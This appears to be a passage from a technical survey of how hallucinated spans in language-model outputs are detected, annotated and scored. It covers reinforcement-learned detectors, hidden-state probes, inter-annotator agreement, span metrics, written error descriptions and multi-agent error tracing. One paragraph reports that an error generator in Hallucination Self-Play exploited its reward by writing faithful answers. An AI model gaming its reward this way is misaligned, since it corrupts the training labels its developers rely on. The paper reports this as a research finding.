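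Lowering the reward for a correct empty list does not help, because normalizing the rewards cancels the change. Suppose that two of four attempts at a faithful output correctly mark nothing. With rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. If a correct empty list earns only 0.5, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.25, and the advantages stay the same. Su and colleagues therefore multiply the advantages themselves by 0.5 whenever the output is faithful, a method they call Class-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO).

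With this change, the 7-billion-parameter model's average recall rose from 0.47 to 0.51, its precision fell from 0.65 to 0.63, and its span F1 rose from 0.54 to 0.56. The same model trained to copy the marks had a span F1 of 0.50. The gain from CAPO itself looks less certain in *SOPO*, where a 4-billion-parameter model had almost the same F1 with and without it. CAPO did shift the balance as intended, toward higher recall and lower precision.

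*SOPO* criticizes the reward more broadly because a single number has to reflect whether the model found the error, marked all of it and got the boundaries right. For a very short span, one extra token can sharply reduce the reward even when the model has correctly identified the error. On a hard example, every attempt may earn 0. The advantages are then all 0, so the model learns nothing from that example.

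*SOPO* addresses this by adding feedback in words. After a poor attempt, a larger teacher model, which has the correct answer, points out the faulty reasoning step and asks a guiding question without revealing the answer. The model then tries again, for up to six turns. Each extra turn reduces the reward, to keep the model from relying on hints. The finished detector runs without a teacher. Letting the teacher reveal the answer lowered the detector's final F1 by 1.7 points, apparently because the detector overfitted the training examples.

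The next table compares detectors on the RAGTruth test set. The figures come from *SOPO*, which recalculated the RL4HS scores because Su and colleagues had averaged the three tasks instead of pooling them.

| Detector | Training | Precision | Recall | Span F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | prompt only | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| o3 | prompt only | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| RL4HS, 7B | reinforcement, CAPO | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
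| RL4HS, 14B | reinforcement, CAPO | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| LettuceDetect-large, 0.4B | copying marks | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| *SOPO* baseline, 4B | reinforcement, GRPO | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| *SOPO* baseline, 4B | reinforcement, CAPO | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| *SOPO*, 4B | reinforcement with hints | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

With hints, the score averaged 3.6 points above the CAPO baseline over ten test runs, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 5.8. However, the researchers trained each model only once, so some of the difference could be luck in training. The result shows that span F1 works better as a reward with extra guidance. It doesn't prove that span F1 is a bad reward, because *SOPO* still uses it.

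The full hints helped least, and only a little, on the shortest spans, typically a wrong number or date such as "2015", presumably because finding such errors mostly requires comparing two strings. On slightly longer phrases with subtle errors of logic, the average F1 rose from 0.31 with GRPO to 0.56 with the full hints.

LettuceDetect-large matches the RL4HS model with about one thirty-fifth of the parameters and no written reasoning, but it scores lower on summaries (0.45 against 0.58). Reasoning may matter more when a model has to compare an output with a whole article.

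GPT-5 and o3 have higher recall than any of the trained detectors in the table but much lower precision, because they mark a lot of text that RAGTruth's annotators left unmarked. Some of this is probably over-flagging, but some may be errors that the annotators missed, or phrases that they would have marked more narrowly. Prompted models have to guess the annotators' conventions, which trained detectors learn in training. Su and colleagues' 7B model clearly beat GPT-5 after training on all three tasks, but when they left one task out of the training data and tested on it, they described the model only as competitive with GPT-5.

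Written reasoning partly supplies the step that token classifiers lack, but it is not always informative. In an example from Su and colleagues, an article about a restaurant mentions catering services, which the source data does not list. In its reasoning before training, the model wrongly included catering among the services in the data. After training, it correctly marked "catering services". It described the phrase as inconsistent with the data and suggested "typo or misinterpretation", but did not identify which part of the data it had checked. Su and colleagues regard this reasoning as genuine and faithful, but one example cannot establish that. A reader who wanted to confirm the error would still have to search the source.

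### Classifiers on hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents every token in a text as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A small classifier, called a probe, can learn to recognise the hidden states that accompany errors.

Many of these detectors do not receive a source. They judge whether a statement is true, or at least whether the model's internal state resembles its state during false statements. If the Leeds clinic opened in 2015 but the source misprints the year, a perfect detector of this kind would accept "2015", while a perfect faithfulness detector would flag it. Scores for the two kinds of detector therefore can't be compared, even on the same dataset. The 2B generator has the Wikipedia passage when it checks a PsiloQA answer, but a probe on a model that answered from memory does not.

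*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts et al., 2026) uses two probes on Gemma-3-12B, an open model. The first finds spans that make a factual claim, and the second estimates whether each claim is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the training labels by extracting claims from long answers and checking them by web search. The researchers found that using separate probes for the two tasks was critical for catching errors reliably. They then trained Gemma to retract or correct the claims that the probes flagged. The whole system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but this figure reflects the corrections as well as the probes, so it doesn't measure how well the probes locate false claims.

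Gupta and Buscaldi instead predict the B, I and O labels from hidden states. They compare average states for factual and hallucinated text, select the layers where the two differ most, and train several classifiers on the states from those layers. They test on PsiloQA answers by two small models, SmolLM2 and TinyLlama, and on RAGTruth answers by Mistral-7B. The table gives the best F1 any classifier reached, next to the share of tokens with each label.

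| Writer of the answers | B tokens | Best F1 for B | I tokens | Best F1 for I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 2.4% | 0.35 | 26.6% | 0.50 |
| TinyLlama | 2.2% | 0.34 | 57.1% | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.28 | 5.2% | 0.46 |

The 0.46 on Mistral's text is a better result than the 0.80 on TinyLlama's. So much of TinyLlama's text is wrong that labelling every token "I" would score 0.73, while the same strategy would score only 0.10 on Mistral's.

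Finding the first token of an error (B) is much harder than recognising the tokens that continue it (I). The first token matters most for short errors, and if "2015" is a single token, that token is the whole error. One of the classifiers adds a layer that rules out impossible sequences, such as an I without a B before it. For SmolLM2, this layer raised precision for B from 0.29 to 0.42 but lowered recall from 0.40 to 0.24. The Mistral test set contains only 57 B tokens, so small differences in B scores there mean little.

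Gupta and Buscaldi also gave the text to a second model and trained the classifier on that model's hidden states. This classifier found the beginnings of errors at least as well as one trained on the states of the model that wrote the text, even in cases where the second model was smaller. If the finding holds up, the useful signal is not specific to the model that made the errors, and the method could also check text from commercial models, whose hidden states outsiders cannot read. So far the evidence comes from small models and from scores for the beginnings of errors rather than complete spans.

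### Inserted errors and machine-made labels

Researchers trained most of these detectors on errors that a machine inserted or marked, and often tested them on the same kind of error. Inserted errors have exact positions, so there is no dispute about where each one starts and ends. But detectors that score well on them may not do as well on errors that models make on their own.

The generator from Kovács and colleagues scored 0.87 on README files and 0.82 on Wikipedia pages, both with inserted errors, but 0.57 on RAGTruth, where the errors are natural and people marked them. The lower score may be because natural errors are harder to find, but human marks are also less consistent and RAGTruth has different tasks, and the comparison can't separate these causes.

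Inserted errors also leave out entire kinds of mistakes. The model that inserted them was instructed to make one or two changes, each as small as possible, covering less than 30% of the answer. The data would therefore never include an output that reverses a study's conclusion throughout, like those Chen and colleagues set aside in their medical test. A detector trained this way is not trained on errors that have no clear location, and missing them does not lower its score.

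A detector might learn to recognise the style of machine-written text instead of checking it against the source. In the code examples, the correct answers are fixes by human programmers and the wrong parts come from a language model, Gemma 4 31B, so a detector could score well by spotting words that don't fit the surrounding code. Kovács and colleagues removed some obvious clues, such as the word "incorrect", but they do not report a stronger check, which is to run the detector without the source. If it still found most of the errors, it would be relying on style.

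The detector and the model that inserted most of the other errors both belong to the Qwen family, but there is no sign in the scores that this helped the detector. Its lead over a detector trained from another company's model was smaller on Wikipedia pages, where Qwen inserted the errors (0.03), than on code, where Gemma did (0.10).

The trained detectors have an advantage over the others in the comparison because their training and test errors came from the same process. The gap on code between 0.60 and 0.22 therefore shows how much training on this task helps, not that a two-billion-parameter model is generally better at finding errors than one with 550 billion.

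The share of answers that are unfaithful also affects how often a detector's flags are right. About half of the inserted-error examples contain an error, far more than in many real uses. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfaithful answers and 10% of faithful ones. If half of all answers are unfaithful, 90% of its flags are right, but that falls to 32% if only 5% are unfaithful. Kovács and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not measure how common hallucinations are in practice.

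When a model marks the natural errors in a test set, as GPT-4o did for PsiloQA, the score measures agreement with that model. A detector tested on PsiloQA therefore loses points for finding an error that GPT-4o missed and gains points for repeating GPT-4o's mistakes. Human review can reduce this problem. Kovács and colleagues reviewed all 2,038 code examples in their test set with the help of Claude Sonnet 4.6. They narrowed or otherwise corrected the boundaries of 235 spans, dropped 23 invalid spans and removed 23 examples. Nobody reviewed the training examples or the other new test sets in the same way.

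Inserted errors can also become too easy to be useful. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, argue that a fixed generator keeps making the same kinds of error, so the detector soon stops improving. They train the generator as well, rewarding it for errors that the detector often misses but sometimes catches. The generator quickly learned to exploit this reward by writing faithful answers. The detector rightly accepted these, but the system counted each one as a missed error and would have trained the detector on false labels. So the researchers added checks that an answer contradicts the source or adds something to it.

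This produces harder examples but loses the locations of the errors. A small generator can't reliably identify which of its own words are wrong, so Yang and colleagues reward the detector only for correctly deciding whether an answer contains an error. The detector still lists spans, but during this stage of training it gets the full reward for a correct decision even if the spans are wrong.

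## How error spans are annotated and scored

Span detectors are scored against reference marks, which usually come from people. This is fair only if careful people would mark the same words, which requires each error to have one definite location, but many errors have no such location.

### Three hard cases

Two annotators may find the same mistake but mark different spans, such as "2015" and "in 2015" in the Osei output. *SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Vázquez, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) describes how annotators handled such cases in Mu-SHROOM, a competition in finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages. They highlighted the fewest characters that would have to be edited or deleted to make an answer correct. Taken literally, this rule covers only the "5" in "2015", but annotators were also instructed to concentrate on content words.

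In other cases every word is correct and only the relation between them is wrong. Suppose the Osei source said that Dr Osei opened a clinic in Leeds in 2012 and another in York in 2015. Changing either "Leeds" to "York" or "2015" to "2012" would then correct the sentence "Dr Osei opened a clinic in Leeds in 2015". The Mu-SHROOM rule favours marking the year because that edit is smaller, but the size of the edit is poor evidence that the year is the error. Durmus and colleagues met a similar problem with the sentence "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday." At least one of the names must be wrong, but their crowd workers often disagreed about whether such sentences were faithful.

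An error can also extend over a whole sentence, as in "Dr Osei left Leeds without a clinic." An annotator could mark "without", everything after "Osei", or the entire sentence. Under the fewest-characters rule, the annotator would mark only "out", since deleting it leaves "left Leeds with a clinic", which is roughly right. That mark would not show a reader that the sentence means the opposite of the source. Chen and colleagues excluded reversed conclusions like this from their medical test, and a written description may suit such errors better than a span.

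### Agreement corrected for chance

Most words in an output are correct, so two annotators who mark very little will agree on most words whatever they mark. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of words on which the annotators agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Fleiss' kappa, which works for any number of annotators, estimates Pₑ from how often the annotators use each label overall.

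The Osei output has ten words. If one annotator marks "2015" and the other "in 2015", they agree on nine words, so Pₒ is 0.9. Together they made 3 of 20 possible marks, or 15%, so Pₑ is 0.15² + 0.85² = 0.745 and kappa is 0.61. If one marks "2015" and the other "Leeds", they still agree on eight of the ten words, but Pₑ is now 0.82 and kappa is −0.11.

Fleiss' kappa for the marked tokens in CLIFF was 0.35, about half the agreement on single relations. This means the annotators' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. The score does not distinguish disagreements about span boundaries from errors that only one annotator noticed.

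Judging whole texts is not always easier than marking spans. *STORYSUMM* (2024) tested two procedures in which people labelled entire story summaries, one using experts and the other a hybrid method, and kappa was only 0.2 to 0.4. Both procedures caught 93% of the easy unfaithful summaries, but the experts caught 52% of the hard ones and the hybrid method 76%.

### Agreement on texts and agreement on spans

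People can agree that a text contains an error without agreeing where it is. The annotators who marked "2015" and "Leeds" above would agree on the label "unfaithful", although their marks don't overlap. For RAGTruth, Rykov and colleagues cite annotator consistency of 91.8% on whole responses and 78.8% on spans.

Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood (2026), in *HotelCheckSpan*, studied span annotation in summaries of hotel descriptions, which mix facts with advertising. Annotators marked spans as incorrect, misleading or not checkable. If a hotel is ten minutes from the sea and is described in its summary as "right by the beach", one annotator might mark the phrase as misleading while another accepts the exaggeration. The researchers found that agreement on whole examples can hide disagreement on spans, and that annotators differed in both where they placed a span and which type they chose.

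*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025) added labels for such borderline cases. Its annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked suspect spans in 750 summaries and wrote a note explaining each one. A span could be "unwanted", "benign" (not in the passage, but acceptable because common knowledge or logic supports it) or "questionable" (people may disagree about it). To measure agreement, the researchers gave each summary the worst label of any of its spans and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as kappa. Alpha was 0.749 for separating consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, 0.679 with "benign" as a third class, and 0.582 with "questionable" as the third class instead.

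These figures don't measure agreement on location, because two annotators who marked different words in a summary could still give it the same label. They were also measured after a second round in which the annotators discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. But the researchers had picked summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary summaries would probably have been easier to label.

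Mu-SHROOM measures annotator agreement character by character. For every character that anyone marked, it takes the share of annotators who marked that character, then averages these shares. If two annotators mark "2015" and a third marks "in 2015", agreement is (4 + 4 + 7) / (3 × 7) = 0.71. On the test data, agreement ranged from 0.49 for English to 0.87 for Italian.

Part of this range comes from the agreement measure. With three annotators, agreement can't fall below 0.33 even if their marks never overlap, because the measure counts only characters that at least one annotator marked. The English outputs had about eleven annotators each, which lowers the minimum to 0.09. When Vázquez and colleagues recomputed English agreement with fewer annotators, it rose, but not enough to explain the whole difference.

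Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, compared 6,280 pairs of English annotations in which both annotators had marked something but not the same text. In 22.3% of these pairs, the annotators had marked the same number of spans and one person's marks lay entirely inside the other's, as "2015" lies inside "in 2015". The other pairs include partial overlaps, which may also be boundary disputes, and spans that only one person marked. A better rule for boundaries would therefore remove some of the disagreement but probably not most of it.

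### The main scores

Researchers have several ways to compare a detector's marks with the reference.

- **Exact match** counts a span only if it begins and ends where the reference span does.
- **Any overlap** counts a span if it shares at least one character with a reference span.
- **Intersection over union (IoU)** divides the number of characters in both markings by the number in either.
- **Character F1** is span F1 counted in characters. Token F1 counts tokens instead.
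- **Span Coverage F1**, which Belikova and Rykov propose, counts a marked span as correct if it lies entirely inside a reference span, and a reference span as found if it contains a marked one.

The table scores four markings of the Osei output when the reference is "2015".

| Marked text | Exact match | Any overlap | IoU | Character F1 | Span Coverage F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in 2015" | 0 | 1 | 4/7 = 0.57 | 0.73 | 0 |
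| "5" | 0 | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 | 0.40 | 1 |
| the whole sentence | 0 | 1 | 4/48 = 0.08 | 0.15 | 0 |
| "clinic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"In 2015" is the best of the four by IoU and character F1, and "5" is the best by Span Coverage F1, but both get the same any-overlap score as a mark on the whole sentence. In *Span-Level Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Morales Agostinho and Zaragoza (2026) showed that the any-overlap score is easy to inflate. They lengthened both ends of every translation error marked by language models, and the score rose although the marks had become less precise. Span Coverage F1, in contrast, does not penalize marks that are too short. Belikova and Rykov marked a single character inside each reference span and got a perfect score while covering 3.1% of the reference text. They recommend reporting Span Coverage F1 together with a score that measures overlap.

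Character F1 can be calculated from IoU as F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two scores always rank two markings of the same text in the same order. Their averages over several texts can disagree, however. Suppose that two outputs each contain a four-character error. One detector marks the first error exactly and misses the second, so it averages 0.50 on both scores. Another marks a ten-character span containing each error, so its average IoU of 0.40 is lower than the first detector's, but its average F1 of 0.57 is higher.

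Both scores also give long errors more weight than short ones. If an output contains a wrong year and an invented 100-character sentence, a detector that finds only the sentence has a character recall of 0.96, although it misses one of the two errors. Perrella and colleagues therefore pair each marked span with at most one reference span, compute precision and recall for each pair, and average over spans, so that every error counts equally.

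People don't score highly on these measures either. Belikova and Rykov compared each Mu-SHROOM annotator's English marks with the majority vote of the other annotators. The annotators averaged 0.29 for exact match, 0.56 for IoU and 0.65 for character F1. The best English system in the competition had an IoU of 0.65, so it matched the majority better than a typical annotator did. The two comparisons use slightly different references, but the gap is plausible because a majority vote smooths out individual habits. A detector with an IoU of 0.65 may therefore be close to the limit of what the reference can measure.

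### Scores for graded labels

A majority vote discards the minority's marks. Mu-SHROOM also keeps graded labels, which record the share of annotators who marked each character. If two of three people mark "2015" and the third marks "in 2015", each character of the year gets 1, each character of "in" and the space after it gets 0.33, and the rest of the output gets 0. A detector returns a probability for each character. Its score is the Spearman correlation between these probabilities and the graded labels, which depends only on the order of the values.

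A detector that assigns a probability of 0.09 to the year, 0.03 to "in" and the space, and 0 to everything else would have a correlation of 1. But unless a team submitted its own marks, the competition turned probabilities into marks with a cut-off of 0.5. This detector would then mark nothing and have an IoU of 0.

Some entries scored above average on one metric and far below average on the other. The English system described in *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Bala, Abubakar and colleagues, 2025) had an IoU of 0.03, against an average of 0.40 for all teams, but its correlation of 0.42 was above the average of 0.37. In Spanish, the ATLANTIS system by Kobus and colleagues won with an IoU of 0.53, but its correlation of 0.01, against an average of 0.33, would have placed it near the bottom.

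The near-zero correlation in Spanish may reflect the submission more than the detector. When a team submitted only marks, the organisers converted them to probabilities of 1 and 0, and marks with an IoU of 0.53 would normally then correlate clearly with the graded labels. The low correlation suggests that the probabilities submitted with the marks carried little information.

### Pooled texts and error-free outputs

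To get one score for a test set, researchers can compute F1 for each text and average the results, or pool all the texts and compute F1 once. The choice matters most when many outputs contain no errors. The usual convention, also used in the reward for RL4HS, scores an error-free output as 1 if the detector marks nothing and 0 if it marks anything. *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* (2025) points out that wrongly marking a single character in such an output therefore lowers the score as much as marking a large span.

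Suppose four of ten outputs each contain one four-character error and the other six are faithful. Detector A marks nothing. Detector B marks all four errors exactly but also marks four correct characters in each of five faithful outputs.

| Detector | F1 averaged over all texts | Pooled F1 | F1 averaged over unfaithful texts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

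Detector A scores higher by the first method even though it finds no errors. Perrella and colleagues found the same effect in 13 systems that locate translation errors. AutoLQA41, whose recall was only about 6%, ranked last when they pooled the texts and first when they averaged over texts. This held for exact match, any overlap and their own partial-credit score. In a separate experiment on older test sets, they randomly deleted some of the errors that language models had marked. This lowered the pooled scores, as it should, but raised the averages over texts. Between 19% and 77% of the translations in those sets had no marked errors, so a detector gained more from marking nothing in them than it lost by missing errors elsewhere.

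Some researchers recommend pooling texts and giving partial credit, but others have adopted only part of this advice. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) pools its texts to avoid overstating the performance of detectors with low recall. Its main score counts an overlap of even one character as a match, which favours long marks, though it also checks other rules. Pooling also lets texts with many errors dominate the result. A pooled F1 does not show how many faithful outputs contain false alarms, which waste reviewers' time. Reporting the share of faithful outputs in which a detector marks something would show this.

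Developers can also tune a detector to the metric instead of the task. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026), which describes a system for finding errors in Arabic dialect translation, reports that widening the marked spans raised the system's score by 0.0090 on the competition's metric but by only 0.0019 on the metric that Perrella and colleagues recommend.

### Disagreement as noise or as information

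One response to disagreement between annotators is to treat it as noise and write better guidelines. Durmus and colleagues had workers decide first whether a sentence was meaningful and only then whether it was faithful. Huang and Lane call for standard definitions of a span, because some of the datasets in their benchmark use minimal spans and others broad ones. In their tests, GPT-5-mini's marks overlapped with 74.9% of the human-marked spans, but marks that were too long averaged 23 words more than the human ones, and those that were too short averaged 31 words fewer.

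Some human marks are also wrong. Huang and Lane had GPT-5.4 classify the 2,524 spans that GPT-5-mini missed completely, and it attributed 64% of them to labelling errors. If it was right, about 16% of all the human marks in the benchmark are errors. No expert checked these classifications, and two related models may share the same weaknesses, so the true share could be much lower. Replacing the annotators with models is not a safe fix, because Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) found in *Real-World Summarization* that language models tended to mark far too little or far too much in hotel summaries.

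The other response is to preserve disagreement in the data. Mu-SHROOM's annotators shared a fairly precise rule but still disagreed about where hallucinations begin and end. For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues encouraged confident annotators to keep their judgments during discussion, and they kept "questionable" as a label. How researchers treat borderline labels can change a ranking. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third among FaithBench's ten models, with hallucinations in 48% of its summaries. When questionable and benign ones also counted, its share rose to 83% and it fell to seventh. With only a yes-or-no label, readers could not have seen that many of its additions were harmless or debatable.

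Each way of handling disagreement between annotators suits a different kind of disagreement. A fixed convention can settle whether a span includes "in" without losing anything, because the choice makes no difference to a reader. Whether "right by the beach" is an error depends on what the reader expects of a hotel summary, and a majority vote would hide that. Graded labels keep both kinds of disagreement but can't separate them. A character with a label of 0.33 may lie at the edge of an error that everyone found, or inside one that only one annotator noticed. The notes in FaithBench make it possible to distinguish these cases because they record the annotator's reason, but Bao and colleagues used neither the notes nor the spans when they scored detectors.

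## Describing an error and showing the evidence

A marked span shows a reader where to look but not what is wrong there. If a detector marks "2015" in the Osei output, the reader has to search the source to find out whether it gives a different year or none. A description of the error, the source passage that reveals it and a correction would save that work. The table gives all three for the wrong year and for an invented council grant.

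| | "2015" | "with a council grant" |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The output dates the opening to 2015, but the source dates it to 2012. | The source does not mention a grant. |
| Source passage | "Dr Amara Osei opened a clinic in Leeds in 2012." | none |
| Correction | Replace "2015" with "2012". | Delete the phrase. |

No single passage can show that a detail is missing from the source. A reader who doubts the description of the grant has to read the whole source, which takes seconds here but could take hours with a long document.

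A description can also explain an error that has no single location. If an output dates the Leeds clinic to 2015, but the source dates it to 2012 and a York clinic to 2015, a description can state that the 2015 clinic was in York without choosing between "Leeds" and "2015" as the error.

### The case for written descriptions

*Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, by Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues, argues that written descriptions should replace the other ways of representing errors. Its main example is a summary that wrongly calls Philips's sales a record and names Amazon as the company under investigation. The summary also states that the police ordered the company to stop operating, although in the source they let it continue.

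Marking names would catch "Amazon" but not "record", which is not a name. With span marking, the first error could be marked as "record", "record number" or "record number of sales", and marking the words about the police order could suggest that someone else gave it. The atomic claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations" fails, but that does not show whether the police, the company or the order is wrong. Question-answer pairs have the same problem when an answer contains several facts, and their questions can inherit errors. A description avoids the ambiguity by giving the reason, for example that in the source the company was allowed to continue.

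This is a good argument for adding descriptions, but a weaker one for dropping spans. A note attached to a span could contain the same explanation, and a program that corrects the output still needs the positions of the characters to replace.

### The FINAL benchmark

Peisakhovsky and colleagues built the FINAL benchmark to test how well language models write such descriptions. They started from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained what was wrong with summaries. About a quarter of these explanations were usable unchanged, and about half only needed splitting into separate errors. The rest needed more work, often because they were vague or incomplete.

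The researchers then prompted GPT-4o to suggest as many further errors as possible and checked the suggestions by hand. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131 and exposed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries that DeFacto listed as consistent. They dropped 181 examples because they could not decide whether a suggestion was right. In one, the summary stated that the astronaut Chris Hadfield had left the space station, while the source reported only that it was time for him to leave. The final benchmark has 1,405 examples, of which 1,121 contain errors. It may still lack errors that both the original annotators and GPT-4o missed, and a better model would lose points for finding them.

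Two correct descriptions of one error can share few words, so word overlap can't score them. Instead, GPT-4o is given the summary, the reference descriptions and the tested model's descriptions, and matches those that concern the same error. Precision and recall here count errors instead of marked text, and repeating an error in other words lowers precision. GPT-4o's matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92 when compared with human matches on 140 examples.

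The judge is instructed to ignore differences in reasoning as well as wording. For the Osei output, the description "The source dates the opening to 2009" would match the reference because both concern the year, even though 2009 appears nowhere in the source. The judge does not receive the source, so it can do little to check the reasoning. FINAL therefore measures whether a model finds errors but not whether it explains them correctly.

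### Results on FINAL

The table gives F1 for the four models, all from 2024.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the errors directly | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Reason freely, then list them | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Claim pipeline | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Yes-or-no verdict first, then reason and list | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
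| The same, with a perfect verdict | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

Reasoning before answering helped every model. The claim pipeline adapts FActScore to describe the errors in each atomic claim and merge duplicates. Free reasoning scored higher than the pipeline on average, but much of the gap comes from Gemini. Without Gemini, free reasoning averages 0.61 and the pipeline 0.59, so the result is only weak evidence against splitting outputs into claims.

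The models were worse at finding errors when they first had to decide whether the summary contained any, because they passed too many faulty summaries as correct. Even the yes-or-no verdicts were better when the models listed the errors and a program counted any non-empty list as "inconsistent". Looking for specific errors apparently made the models check more thoroughly.

Taking the first verdict from the human labels removed every false alarm on error-free summaries but raised the average only from 0.60 to 0.63. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in finding the right errors within faulty summaries.

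The abstract of the version published in July 2026 still reports four models and a best F1 of 0.67. Newer models would probably do better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. It tested whether models could judge single claims against a document. Across twelve datasets, GPT-5.2 averaged an F1 of 86.1% and GPT-4o averaged 76.1%. These scores can't be compared with those on FINAL, because the task requires only a verdict on each claim.

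### Omissions and true additions

Peisakhovsky and colleagues sorted 100 false alarms and 150 missed errors from each model by hand. In the two most common kinds of false alarm, the model either failed to draw an obvious inference from the source or reported an omission from the summary, although its instructions were to check only what the summary contained. A model that made the second mistake on the Osei output would report the missing "Amara" as an error.

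The largest group of missed errors was facts that are true but absent from the source. These made up 102 of the 150 errors in GPT-4o's sample, while false additions made up 17. In one example, the source mentions an unnamed asteroid on which a Japanese spacecraft landed, and the summary correctly names it Ryugu.

The researchers suspected that the models accepted these details because they matched the models' existing knowledge. They wrote a question about each added detail and measured the probability GPT-4o assigned to that detail as the answer. For the true additions, most probabilities were close to 1. They then replaced each true detail with a similar but false one, such as another British city for London. The source did not support either version, so a model that relied only on the source would have treated both the same way. Yet the models detected 88.1% of the false replacements.

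Some of the missed errors might have been found on a second attempt anyway, but that is unlikely to explain such a high rate. The models were partly checking facts against their own knowledge, a tendency that Ramprasad and Wallace also found in GPT-4o-mini. A true addition may do little harm to a casual reader, but it matters more in a summary of a witness statement, where the reader needs to know what the witness said.

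### Aligning each word with the source

FINAL doesn't require models to point to the evidence. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) presents a detector that links each word of the output to a word in the source. The detector is based on the idea that if an output is faithful, a model should be able to predict a hidden word in it from the source.

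1. The detector hides one token of the output.
2. An encoder with about 0.4 billion parameters processes the source and the remaining output. It represents the gap and every source token as lists of numbers.
3. The detector finds the source token whose representation is most similar to that of the gap. This token is the proposed evidence, and the similarity is the confidence.
4. If the confidence is below 0.68, the detector flags the hidden token.

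In training, the detector hides whole phrases and replaces each with two markers, one for the start and one for the end. The confidence for a phrase is

c = max [ cos(m₁, dᵢ) + cos(m₂, dⱼ) ], with i ≤ j

Here m₁ and m₂ represent the two markers, dᵢ and dⱼ represent source tokens, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is at most 1. Training minimizes a loss of max(0, 1.4 − c) for a faithful phrase and max(0, c − 0.8) for a hallucinated one, which pushes the confidence c above 1.4 for faithful phrases and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones. People must mark the hallucinations, but they don't have to link the output to the source, which would be expensive.

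On the question-answering part of RAGTruth, the detector had a character F1 of 54.8%, compared with 64.4% for a LettuceDetect classifier built on the same encoder. On news summaries, the scores were 40.3% and 44.6%. Producing the links therefore reduces accuracy somewhat. The method is also slow on long outputs, because it reprocesses the source for every token.

Detection rates differed greatly between types of error, which the averages don't show. The detector found 76% of the obvious additions and 83% of the subtle ones, but only 16% of the obvious contradictions and 18% of the subtle ones. It would therefore probably miss the error in the Osei output. Yamada and Arase explain that a contradicted detail usually has a closely related passage in the source, which raises the confidence.

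The design makes this hard to avoid. Once the detector hides "2015", the remaining text is the same as if the output had given the correct year, so if the year is a single token, the confidence must be identical. The gap works like the question "When did Dr Osei open the clinic?", and "2012" is a good answer. A QA-based metric would then compare "2012" with "2015", but this detector skips the comparison. The remaining text also contains any other errors in the output, as a long question would.

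One of the researchers checked the links for 700 words. Of 588 faithful words, the detector linked 188 to the exact evidence and another 267 to a word in the right sentence or a related one, so 77% of the links were useful. The detector failed to flag 32 of the 41 words that contradicted the source, and only five of the other nine had a useful link. In one success, an output stated that a law applied to employers with "twenty" or more employees, and the detector linked this word to "four" in the source's "four to fifteen".

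The links could still help readers spot contradictions that the detector misses. If a reader clicked on "2015" and saw "2012" highlighted in the source, the mistake would be obvious without a flag. The human check doesn't measure how often this would work, because every missed error received the lowest score regardless of the link.

### Which agent introduced the error

In a system with several models, developers also need to know where an error came from. Deep research systems use several language models, called agents, with separate tasks to search the web and write a report with citations. For example, one agent summarises web pages, a second combines the summaries into notes, and a third, the orchestrator, writes the report. If the notes misdate the Leeds clinic to 2015, the orchestrator can copy the date accurately and still produce a false report.

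Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, check each agent only against the material it received. A language model extracts every passage in that material that supports a sentence. The sentence then goes through a series of entailment checks.

1. If the passages do not fully support the sentence, the agent has hallucinated.
2. If they support it only with the help of passages that have no citation, the agent has relied on uncited input.
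3. If the sentence itself has no citation, the error is an uncited output.
4. If the sentence has citations but they do not cover the passages it needs, its citations are insufficient.

The method traces an error in the final report by first checking the orchestrator's sentence. If that sentence passes every check, the method moves to the agent that wrote the supporting passage and repeats the checks. It stops when it finds an error or reaches an original web page.

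In Nvidia's AI-Q system, 84.7% of the errors in final reports were traced to the orchestrator, and about 31% of all the errors were hallucinations. Yet the orchestrator made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sampled sentences, compared with 70.8% for the agent that writes notes, presumably because many faulty notes never reach the report. The tracing method may also overstate the orchestrator's share, because it works back from the report and stops at the first error it finds. If a note misreads a web page and the orchestrator then drops the citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error.

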